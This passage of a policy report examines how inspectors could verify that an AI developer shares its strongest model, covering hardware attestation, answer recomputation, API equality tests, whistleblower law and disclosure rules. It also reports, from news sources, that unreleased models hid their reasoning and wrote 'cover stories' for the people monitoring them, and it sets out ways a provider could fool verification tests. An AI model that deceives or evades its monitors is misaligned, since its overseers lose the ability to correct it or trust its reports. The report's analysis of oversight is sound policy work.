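Hardware is a bigger obstacle. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher overhead, about 20%, on Nvidia's older H100, and points out that only certain Nvidia chips offer this protection. Companies that serve models on Google's or Amazon's own chips would need an expensive redesign.

Recipients also have to trust the chip's manufacturer to have designed the protection well and kept its signing keys safe. Someone must have read the serving software carefully, because attestation proves only that the machine started the approved program, and a dishonest program could hash N4 and then answer with another model. Recipients depend on the inspector to have tested the file behind the hash, since a commitment fixes particular weights and not a marketing name (Lim and Yong, 2026, *Seal, Then Sample*).

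Physical access is another concern. Companies usually buy this kind of protection to keep a cloud operator away from their data, but here the operator is Northgate itself, which has engineers, unlimited time with the machines and a strong reason to break into them. Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of the protection but did not test whether it would withstand an attack. An inspector could reduce the risk by sealing the machines or having another company house them.

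Northgate will also want to improve N4, and every change to the weights produces a new hash. The hash doesn't show whether the company has fixed a small fault or swapped in a much weaker model. A sensible rule would require Northgate to register each new hash in a public, dated log before recipients get the model, and let the inspector run a short comparison with the previous version. Urgent security fixes could go out first and be tested within a few days. Companies often serve compressed copies, which store each weight in fewer bits. A compressed copy has its own hash and may be slightly less capable, so the inspector should test and register the copy that recipients use.

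### Recomputing a sample of answers

An inspector with a copy of N4 can check its answers without trusting Northgate's machines. The inspector runs a recipient's prompt through the copy and checks whether the output matches the answer the recipient got.

This is hard because language models normally choose each token partly at random. Even without that randomness, the small rounding differences that affect a repeated training run can change an answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large model produced 80 different outputs when given the same input 1,000 times with the randomness turned off.

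The method makes the randomness repeatable. The model gives every possible next token a score, the software adds a random number to each score, and the model writes the token with the highest total. Suppose "cat" scores 5.0 and "dog" scores 4.8, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 5.3 and 5.7, so the model writes "dog". The random numbers come from a starting value called a *seed*. A checker who knows the seed gets the same random numbers and should also get "dog", unless rounding has changed the outcome of a near tie. If the company's answer has "cat" instead, the checker records the difference of 0.4 and averages such differences over many tokens, and this average stays small if the company is honest.

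More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the company was honest. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. Detecting smaller changes took thousands of tokens, because a slightly altered model still chooses the same token more than 95% of the time. Checking an answer is three to five times as fast as generating it, because the checker can process the whole answer at once. Differences between types of chip made the subtlest changes hard to detect in one of the three models tested.

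*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that a checker often doesn't need to allow for rounding differences. If the company records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model between chips and how many requests it processed together at each step, rerunning the calculation usually gives the same results to the last bit. Some compressed models were an exception, because their software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also reproduced the calculations of several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors, though the full test used a model with only 4 billion weights.

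An inspector who recomputes answers exactly can tell whether each one matches, so a random sample is enough. Checking 3,200 answers gives a 96% chance of catching a company that misreports one answer in a thousand, however many answers it produces in total. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that rechecking 3,200 typical answers in a day would take three server processors, or at least thirty processors if they also had to imitate another chip.

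The inspector should get the prompts and answers from recipients, because Northgate could doctor its own logs. Northgate also has to fix the seed before it generates an answer, or it could search afterwards for a seed that fits the answer. The inspector also needs the weights, which Northgate will be reluctant to hand over. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) suggests recomputing blocks of a secret model inside protected hardware, allowing for rounding. The check then depends on that hardware again, but the inspector could own the machine.

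Karvonen and colleagues also tested a faster check, in which the company sends a compressed record of the model's internal calculations with each answer. Two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit copy. The record shows that the declared model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A company could write an answer with a weak model, run it through the declared one and send a valid record. Karvonen and colleagues consider this a minor problem because the trick saves no money. That reasoning applies to a cloud provider trying to cut costs, but Northgate would want to keep a capability from its rivals and might be willing to pay to run both models.

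### Comparing answers from outside

A recipient who has neither the weights nor the company's cooperation can still collect answers through the API and compare them with answers known to come from the declared model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a cheap way to do this. They gave each model 25 short passages from Wikipedia and asked it to continue them, about ten times per passage. They then counted how many tokens two continuations of the same passage had in common, position by position, and calculated

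difference = average match within the reference + average match within the API's answers − 2 × average match between them.

If pairs of reference answers share 12 tokens on average, pairs of API answers also share 12, and mixed pairs share 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. Two samples from the same model would give a value near zero. To check whether 6 could be chance, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as high as 6, the tester concludes that the API is serving something different.

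With ten answers per passage, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. It could almost always tell unrelated models apart, but when it compared characters rather than tokens, it distinguished the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion-weight version only 75% of the time. A company holding back capability might substitute a smaller related model in this way. When the researchers tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

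Later studies have been less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the same test detected 8-bit compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time. Text classifiers did no better than guessing. Asking a model its name is also unreliable, since a hidden instruction can make it claim to be Llama. A company can weaken these tests further by sending only some requests to a substitute, or by recognising the tester's questions and sending those to the real model. The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens are much better evidence, but companies often withhold them. In March 2025 OpenAI's API could return them for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic's returned none.

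*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test by Gao and colleagues to three unofficial resellers of well-known models. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that differed from OpenAI's. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the questions asked.

Tests can also wrongly flag honest changes, such as when a company adjusts its hidden instructions or the amount of randomness in its answers without changing the weights. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises several recent tests for comparing a service with only one configuration of the declared model, which makes a harmless adjustment look like a substitution. Fingerprints that pick the most similar known model can also miss a real substitution, because a weakened derivative of N4 may still resemble N4 more than any other known model.

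*API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a test meant to tolerate honest adjustments while still detecting a substitute that answers only some requests. The test measures each answer's "surprise", or how unlikely the declared model would be to produce it, and compares that with the surprise of the model's own typical answers. If the model's own answers have an average surprise of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, an answer with a surprise of 115 is three standard deviations above average. An honest adjustment shifts the surprise of all the answers together, while a substitute produces a few outliers. Older tests, when modified to tolerate the same adjustments, could not detect a substitute answering 10% of 200 requests. But the new test also needs the declared model to score the answers, and an ordinary customer of a closed developer doesn't have that model.

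The lack of a reference limits all outside tests of closed models. Gao and colleagues could download Llama, but nobody outside Northgate can download N4. An inspector could solve this by generating reference answers from the registered weights and giving them to recipients. The inspector could also compare the recipients' service with the one Northgate's staff use for N4, or compare this month's answers with last month's to find unannounced changes.

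### Where zero-knowledge proofs stand

In principle, Northgate could use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets someone check a calculation without seeing its secret inputs, to show that the committed weights produced an answer. This wouldn't require protected hardware, but it is still far too slow for routine use with large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion weights, plus 986 seconds of preparation. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about six weeks.

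Lim and Yong reduce the work by proving only a random part of each calculation. They divided a run of Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023, into 163 parts and proved five of them in 21 minutes. If exactly one of the other parts were false, the check would have had less than a 2% chance of finding it. Their prototype doesn't guarantee that the weights stay secret. The proofs also cover a simplified version of the model, whose most likely next token matched the original's roughly 85% of the time in their tests.

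Guo and colleagues instead prove only a few randomly chosen requests, which adds about 1% to the cost of running the service. They assume that a dishonest company cheats on at least 10% of requests to save money and can't tell auditors from customers. They explicitly exclude a company that would spend more to serve a different model, which is a real possibility under a duty to share.

### Finding a rare limit

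Some changes affect very few requests, such as the 0.03% that Anthropic expected its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 to affect. If an inspector sends *n* random requests, the formula for spot-checking a training log gives the chance that at least one of them meets such a limit:

1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ.

For 1,000 requests this is 26%, and for 10,000 it is 95%. Even then, the expected number of affected requests is only three.

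As in a matched test, the inspector is much more likely to detect a limit by concentrating on subjects the company has a reason to restrict. If the limit affects 30% of requests about training language models, nine such requests have a 96% chance of triggering it at least once. The requests should resemble a rival developer's real work, so that the company doesn't recognise them as a test.

An inspector can encounter the limit without recognising it. Suppose N4 normally solves 60% of tasks in some field and solves 45% when Northgate weakens it. If one answer is wrong, the inspector can't tell whether Northgate interfered, because the normal model also fails 40% of the time. The inspector therefore has to compare the model's success rate with that of an unrestricted copy, without knowing which requests were affected.

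If 30% of the aimed requests are affected, the average success rate falls from 60% to 55.5%. Detecting that drop takes about 1,900 requests to each version, assuming separate samples, 5% significance and 80% power. In random traffic the average falls by less than 0.005 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 1.9 billion requests to each version under the same assumptions. Aimed requests are a thousand times as likely to be affected, which reduces the number needed by a factor of a million.

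Cryptographic audits can face a similar problem. Guo and colleagues calculate that an auditor needs about 3,000 requests if the company cheats on 10% of them and the auditor can recognise only 1% of the dishonest answers. If the company cheats on 0.03%, their formula gives about a million.

Exact recomputation largely avoids this difficulty, because a single mismatch is evidence even if the answer looks good. An inspector who recomputed 10,000 random answers would have a 95% chance of including an affected one, and would probably recognise it if the limit had changed any of the tokens. But the inspector must start from the prompt the recipient sent. If Northgate secretly added an instruction to the prompt and the inspector recomputed from that altered copy, the answers would still match.

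### What a matching hash can miss

A company can make a model less useful in many ways without changing its stored weights. For example, it can change the *system prompt*, the standing instructions it places before each user's request. The table shows how an inspector could detect this and other changes.

| Change to the service | Does the hash of N4's weights change? | How an inspector could detect it |
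|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | No | A signed record of everything the model received |
| Filter that blocks some requests | No | Counting refusals and missing answers |
| Steering during the calculation | No | Recomputing answers, or reading the attested software |
| Small set of added weights | Only if the hash covers them | Hashing everything the machine loads |
| Sending some requests to a weaker model | No | A signature on every answer |
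| Less reasoning time | No | A signed record of the settings and tokens used |

The remedy is to attest to the whole service and each answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a signed statement that links the model's hash, the input, the system prompt and the output. A recipient could use this statement to check that the input is the one they sent and that N4 produced the answer. If Northgate's software passed the request to a weaker model, the signed statement would be missing or contain the wrong hash.

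This would give the inspector much more work, because someone has to read each new version of the software before approving its hash. If Northgate has good reason to keep some filters secret, the inspector could review them privately and give recipients only the hash of the approved version. Recipients would then know that nothing had changed since the review, but they would have to trust the inspector's judgement that the filters were fair.

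### Why a second model stays hidden

These checks only compare a service with a declared model. If every answer from Northgate carries a valid signature, every recomputed token matches, and no outside test finds a difference, recipients can be confident that they are using N4. The checks would not reveal that N5 is running on another cluster.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing AI models much as American regulators certify aircraft. It lists unsanctioned deployment, such as use inside the company, as the first difficulty of enforcement.

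An inspector could detect N5 if every large cluster had to attest to everything it ran. RAND's verification paper already includes secure chip features as one of its six layers. Under such a rule, Northgate's machines would regularly send the inspector signed hashes of the models they had loaded, and the inspector would compare these with the declared list and find that N5's hash was not on it. The inspector still wouldn't know whether N5 was stronger than N4, but could ask for the model and test it.

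The log would contain many unfamiliar hashes, because training changes the weights at every step and researchers load thousands of experimental models that never become useful. The inspector could ignore most of them by sorting the hashes by chip-hours spent running each model, since a model that does much of the company's research would appear at the top. Northgate could try to disguise N5 by changing a few weights every hour, so the log would also have to record which earlier file each model came from.

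A compute ledger shows how many chips the company has, so the inspector could treat any chip-hours without a report as unexplained work. Northgate might also mix undeclared requests with declared ones on an attested machine. Cankaya's exact recomputation could help detect them, because the number of requests a chip processes together often affects how it rounds its results.

Such a system would be expensive and is a long way from ready. If Northgate used all its chips for training and they slowed by 10%, it would lose slightly more computing power each year than it used to pretrain N5. Asad and Grunseid tested only one machine, and did not measure the overhead of attestation or of protected traffic between machines. Older chips and those without the necessary features would have to be replaced or exempted, and Northgate could run N5 on any exempted chips.

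A rule for large clusters would also miss small ones. In the ledger example, Northgate's directors generated a billion tokens a day with N5, which would need only about two dozen chips, or three machines. Once N5's weights were on those machines, its use would leave no trace in the main cluster's attestations, and perhaps only the directors and the engineers who set up the machines would know about it.

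## Employees' reports and public signs of an unreleased model

If N5 runs on three machines that no inspector knows about, the best evidence of it may come from someone who has used it. Staff see which models their software offers them, what the company calls each one and when a new one arrives, none of which a test of the shared model can show. They also know who can't use N5, because some of them have asked for access and not got it. An engineer who has used N5 for real work for six weeks has a fair idea of how much better it is than N4.

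Anthropic staff knew about one such model at least a month before the public did. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a risk report of 14 August in which the company disclosed Model 2, which seemed stronger than Mythos 5 and which it did not plan to release. Employees were using the model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report covered events only up to 15 July.

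Employees can honestly disagree about how strong a model is. On Anthropic's capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A researcher might call Model 2 much stronger while a colleague in another department barely notices the difference. An inspector who receives a report should therefore ask what the employee used the model for.

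### What the sources told Axios

The best-known accounts of unreleased models come from the Axios story of 24 November 2026, for which Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

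OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied having much stronger models.

The story is good evidence that such models exist at both companies, but much weaker evidence of how large the gap is. Mills does not name or count the models, report when staff began using them or how many people could, or put a number on "far more powerful." Some of the two dozen sources may only have heard about the models from colleagues, and their accounts are not independent if they all followed the same internal argument.

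Ten days later, Anthropic published scores that put its strongest internal model roughly three and a half months of progress ahead of its best public one. If the sources meant that model, they were right that it was stronger, but many readers had probably imagined a bigger lead. A regulator could not have fined anyone based on the Axios story, but it could have asked both companies which models their staff had used since the last public release, a question with a definite answer.

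### Would the law protect the person who reports?

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a breach of the law or a serious danger. Keeping a strong model secret may be neither.

Among American states with relevant rules, California has gone furthest, with SB 53, enacted in September 2025. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a suspected violation of SB 53 to the authorities, as California already allowed for other laws. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a "catastrophic risk" even when nobody has broken a law. The danger must be specific and substantial, and the risk must be of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

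The definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* includes risks from developing, storing and using a model, so it can apply to an unreleased one. But it covers only a few types of incident, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. LawAI points out that a cyberattack of any size doesn't count if a person directs it. The definition therefore mostly leaves out the danger that worries Forethought, that a few people could seize power using AI that nobody else has.

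Suppose an engineer at Northgate wants to report that the company is hiding N5. If Northgate has no duty to share and has made no false statement, hiding N5 breaks no law and the engineer probably has no protection. The engineer has a stronger claim to protection if Northgate has published a risk assessment that treats N4 as its strongest model. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the engineer could reasonably believe that the assessment was one. If a law required Northgate to share its best model, hiding N5 would itself be illegal, and any employee in California could report it. A legal duty to share would therefore remove most of this gap in protection without any change to whistleblower law, but a voluntary pledge would not.

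California's protection also doesn't extend to contractors or to outside firms that evaluate models, though both may see internal models. The authorities can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial sum for a large developer, although the employee can also sue for damages. SB 53 protects reports to officials and certain people inside the company but not to journalists, so Mills's sources could not have relied on it. It applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that built strong models with smaller training runs would not be covered, though California's general law would still protect employees who reported a violation.

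Large developers must also give these risk-management staff an anonymous internal channel. The person who makes a report gets monthly updates, and the board hears about reports every quarter. This could work well if a research team had hidden a model from the company's leaders. If the directors were using N5 themselves, the report would mainly warn them that someone had noticed.

The European Union's rules are broader in some respects. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI anonymously send reports and documents to the EU's AI Office and answer follow-up questions. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, contractors and suppliers can use it too. Users can report breaches of the AI Act and also activities that might endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. A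 report about N5 could plausibly fit that wording even if Northgate had broken no rule, though the AI Office might decide that it had no power to act.

Legal protection against retaliation for these reports began only on 2 August 2026, and AIWI says it covers only people with a contract under EU law. Most engineers in San Francisco would therefore have to rely on the AI Office to keep their names secret. The process can also be slow. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the AI Office has three months, or six in exceptional cases, to tell the person what it has done. Many of the leads that developers' unreleased models have had over their released ones would have ended by then.

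A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover more people than SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it went to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions. It appears to still be there, since LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no further action as of June 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

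The U.S. Senate text protects contractors and former employees, and lets them take their concerns to any member of Congress. This would suit a duty to share, since legislators are among the people who should get the model. The bill covers violations of federal law related to AI, and failures to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no threshold of 50 deaths. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would have to prove only that they had acted in good faith, not that anyone had broken the law. But a model that is merely better than the public one is not obviously a specific danger, so under this bill too, the engineer would be much safer if Congress had also made sharing compulsory.

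### How many people can keep a secret

A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows about N5 has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any one year, and that each decides independently. If *n* people know, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ.

The chance of a report is 63% with 200 people and about 10% with 20. Over fifteen weeks, the time between the first internal use of Mythos and the release of a comparable public model, it is 25% and 3%. A company that wants only a temporary lead can therefore be fairly confident that nobody will report it in time.

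Nobody has measured the 0.5% chance that an employee would report, and the assumption of independence is doubtful because colleagues share the same managers, grievances and news. Suppose that at one company in ten, staff are so unhappy that each has a 5% chance of reporting, and that nobody at the other nine would ever report. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance of a report from a randomly chosen company is now 10% if 200 people know and 6% if 20 people do. Telling ten times as many people adds only about four percentage points, because nobody at most companies would report however many knew.

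Differences between individuals, by contrast, slightly raise the chance of at least one report. If ten of the 200 each have a 10% chance of reporting and the rest have none, the chance rises to 65%. But Northgate chooses who works on N5. If it can guess who those ten are and keeps them off the project, the chance falls to zero.

The Axios story suggests that people do influence one another. More than two dozen spoke for a single article, during an argument that was troubling both companies. The story doesn't show that 0.5% is too low, because talking anonymously to a reporter in general terms is much easier than filing a formal complaint about a named model.

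Restricting access to N5 would help Northgate hide it, but N5 is of little use in research if hardly anyone can use it. A model that staff use as heavily as Anthropic's staff used Model 2 would be difficult to hide for long. This trade-off weakens as AI systems take over the research. If N5 can run experiments by itself, 20 people may be able to supervise work that used to need 200.

### Why people stay silent

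The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites allegations that AI companies use restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which discourage current and former staff from coming forward. According to the text on FindLaw, SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports. Employees also could not sign away their rights under the federal bill. But an unenforceable clause can still frighten employees who don't have a lawyer.

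Shares may be a stronger reason for silence. Suppose a Northgate engineer earns $500,000 a year and is due $4 million in shares over the next three years. If Northgate fires the engineer and a court rules a year later that this was illegal, the federal bill's double back pay would come to $1 million plus interest. The engineer would also be entitled to return to the same job and seniority, and to compensatory damages. But the bill doesn't mention shares, so it is unclear whether the engineer would recover those lost in the meantime. A report could also lower the value of shares that the engineer and the engineer's friends already own, especially if hiding a model carried a large fine. Former employees who have sold their shares have less to lose, but what they know goes out of date within months.

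Some reports will be wrong. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions of its models without intending to release them. An employee who saw an unfamiliar name in a menu could easily mistake a failed experiment for a more capable model that the company is hiding. Other employees might exaggerate because they are angry with a manager or want to slow AI development.

Suppose one company in ten is hiding a stronger model, and that its staff have a 63% chance of reporting it within a year, while an honest company has a 20% chance each year of being mistakenly reported. Among 1,000 companies, 63 of the 100 dishonest ones and 180 of the 900 honest ones would be reported, so only 26% of the reported companies would be hiding a model. A report is a good reason to inspect a company but not to punish it, and it is most useful if it contains details an inspector can check. A report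 that says only that a company has a secret model is hard to follow up. If it also gives the model's internal name, the cluster it runs on and a date when someone used it, an inspector could find the job in the company's logs within an hour.

### Asking staff instead of waiting

An inspector can interview employees and ask the company for written assurances, rather than wait for an employee to come forward. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR spoke to key employees and gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to a similar checklist made METR more confident that its test results for GPT-5 were not misleading.

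Companies gave these answers to an assessor they had invited. To find a hidden model, the inspector should choose whom to interview. Suppose 20 of Northgate's 2,000 employees know about N5, and the inspector interviews 100 employees at random. Each of the 20 has a 5% chance of being chosen, so the chance of reaching at least one is about 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If only half of the 20 would answer a direct question truthfully, the chance of learning about N5 is about 40%. That is four times the chance that one of the 20 would volunteer a report within a year, and the interviews might take a week. The inspector could raise the chance further by interviewing mainly the people who manage the clusters.

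Questions to employees should be about facts. In 2026 METR found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people give badly calibrated answers to questions like these. Employees can answer "Which model did you use most last week?" or "Do you know of a model that you aren't allowed to use?" without making that kind of judgement.

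Inspectors can better protect confidentiality by interviewing many people for the same length of time, so that managers can't work out who revealed something. Survey researchers have a stronger method, called *randomised response*. Each employee is asked whether they know of a hidden model and secretly tosses a coin. They say "yes" if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A single "yes" then incriminates nobody, but too many would show that some people know of a hidden model. If all 2,000 employees took part and nobody knew of one, the inspector would expect 1,000 yeses, give or take about 22. If 200 people knew, there would be about 1,100, which is far too many to be chance. If only 20 knew, there would be about 1,010, which the inspector couldn't tell from chance, so the method is least useful when few people know the secret and a regulator most needs help finding it.

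Signed statements make it riskier for employees to stay silent about an unreleased model. Every quarter, the heads of training, infrastructure and security could each sign a list of all the models they know of above a certain size, with a personal penalty for lying. Somebody who would never call a regulator might still refuse to sign a false list. The list should include names and dates, because an executive who signed a statement that Northgate had "no more capable model" could later claim to have thought N5 was unfinished. A signed list proves little about models the signatory doesn't know about, so the inspector should decide who signs.

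### Published results from unreleased models

Outsiders sometimes learn about an unreleased model because its owner shows off what it can do. For example, an unreleased "research" version of Claude produced the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mills adds that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Earlier in the year, an internal OpenAI model had solved three more of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as thezvi noted in *AI #162*.

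A result like this proves that by a certain date the company had an AI system capable of producing it, but not that the underlying model was better than the public one. A "research" version might be a new model or a public model with special tools and far more computing time. In the second case the company has met a duty to share its best weights, but outsiders still can't do what its staff can.

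When a company publishes a result from a model that outsiders don't have, an inspector could ask outsiders to attempt the same problem with the shared model. This works only if the shared model has not seen the answer, so it has to be a version trained before publication. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because if the company's system succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, an equally good one would fail fifty times in a row 95% of the time. The company's records of the successful attempt would be more useful, because they should show which weights it used and how much computing time it needed. A rule could require companies to give an inspector these records whenever they publish such a result.

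Accidents can also reveal an unreleased model. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face to unreleased AI. Fortune (2026) told Anthropic on 26 March that anyone could search a data store containing draft blog posts about Mythos. Anthropic blamed "human error" and closed the store. Its staff had been using Mythos for 30 days by then, and without the mistake the public might not have learned of the model until the official announcement twelve days later.

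### How long companies have waited

The official documents for a new model occasionally give the date when staff began using it. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it first made an early version available internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. For other models, outsiders can only work out the minimum time the developer had the model before release, using the first public evidence that it existed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), but OpenAI had confirmed by 14 August that it was holding the model back.

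| Model | Earliest documented date (2026) | Access for outsiders | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February, first wide internal use | 7 April, selected partners | 42 days |
| First public model of the same class (Claude Fable 5) | 24 February, as above | 9 June, general sale | 105 days |
| Claude Model 2 | 15 July or earlier, internal use | None planned as of 14 August | No end date |
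| GPT-6 Astra | 14 August or earlier, release delayed | 3 September, general sale | At least 20 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 23 September or earlier, METR's observations of a snapshot | November, on release | At least 39 days |

Only Mythos has a stated starting date, which is the day it became widely available inside the company. The researchers who trained it must have been able to run it earlier. The 105-day figure also involves two different models, since Fable 5 was newer than Mythos Preview. It measures how long the public waited for a comparable model, which matters most under a duty to share.

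The true lags for Astra and Mythos 5.2 could be much longer than the minimums. The 20-day minimum for Astra depends entirely on when OpenAI first said publicly that it was delaying the model. If OpenAI had said nothing until the launch, the table would have no row for Astra. A regulator could get better figures by requiring every system card to give the date when anyone at the company first used the model for real work.

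### A company that says nothing

Almost all of these signs exist because a company chose to publish something, so Northgate could easily avoid them. It doesn't have to publish a system card for a model it never releases. If N5 proves a theorem, Northgate can keep the proof secret, or wait until N4's successor is on sale and credit that model. N5's most valuable work would probably be code and research ideas, which would look to outsiders like the work of talented engineers. Outsiders might notice that Northgate's products were improving unusually fast, but a good new training method would have the same effect.

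Anthropic left few signs of its unreleased model Mythos in early 2026, though it had been using the model since February. While OpenAI was publicising its internal model's solutions to Erdős problems, thezvi noted that Anthropic had so far not joined the competition to show what unreleased models could do in mathematics. The Mythos system card confirms that Anthropic's most recent risk report discussed no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. This may not have been concealment, since Mythos was new and such reports can be a month out of date. But an outsider who read every document Anthropic had published by mid-March would have had no reason to suspect that Mythos existed.

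Companies have a reason to disclose their best models, because impressive results attract investors, customers and researchers. In its August risk report, Anthropic also revealed the existence of Model 2 and other things that thezvi says it did not have to disclose. He found this reassuring, assuming the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it", but readers cannot check that assumption.

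A duty to share could make companies less willing to mention unreleased models. In 2026 Anthropic could mention Model 2 without legal consequences, but under such a duty the same mention might be an admission of breaking the law. Companies would then stop crediting results to unreleased models and leave those models out of risk reports, and regulators would lose some of their best clues. To avoid this, the law could treat prompt disclosure as a defence and reserve its heaviest penalties for models that an inspector or an employee had to reveal.

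## Reporting duties and inspection powers

A law can require a company to report on its internal models and can let inspectors check the reports, so that a regulator doesn't have to rely on what the company chooses to publish. As of December 2026, the laws require some reporting but allow very little inspection.

| Rules | Trigger | Are internal-only models covered? | What the company must disclose | Who can inspect | Maximum penalty |
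|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training a model with over 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties also need yearly revenue above $500 million | Yes | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use, about every three months; a public report on each released model | Nobody, under the act | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Yes | Much the same, plus registration of the company | Nobody, under the act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
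| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Training with over 10²⁵ FLOP, for models placed on the EU market | Unclear | Notice to the European Commission; a detailed report on each model placed on the market | The Commission, which can demand documents and access to a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal access framework | A planned release | No | Early access to the model, if the company agrees | Government testers, on agreed terms | None |

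### California and New York

California's law comes closest to requiring reports on a model like N5. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

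The law doesn't require a developer to list its models or state how capable they are. Northgate could report that its internal models pose little risk of mass death and never mention that one of them is better than N4. Northgate's published safety framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that the law never defines "extensively".

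N5 might also fall below the threshold. Its pretraining took 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the formula in the compute ledger, just under the threshold. The law also counts reinforcement learning and other later training, so another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of such training would bring N5 to the threshold.

SB 53 forbids a company from making false statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework, unless it spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The sentence "N4 is our most capable model" is not obviously about either. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the act creates no right of inspection, so the office would have to use its general investigative powers to demand documents. The highest penalty is $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large.

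In July 2025, a stricter draft required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted text does not require them. Amendments cut the top penalty from $10 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

New York copied much of this in its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. In one small improvement, developers need the state's agreement to use any reporting schedule other than the quarterly one.

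The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops or runs a frontier model in New York. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but it doesn't have to list the company's models. A company that gives false information must pay $1,000 for each day it fails to correct it, or $365,000 for a full year.

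The New York law may still be the easiest to extend. A company's statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that runs the scheme, and the company must renew it whenever that information changes materially. The office can also consider new reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. It could therefore try to require a list of internal models by regulation, though a company might argue in court that a list meant to enforce sharing exceeds the act's purpose.

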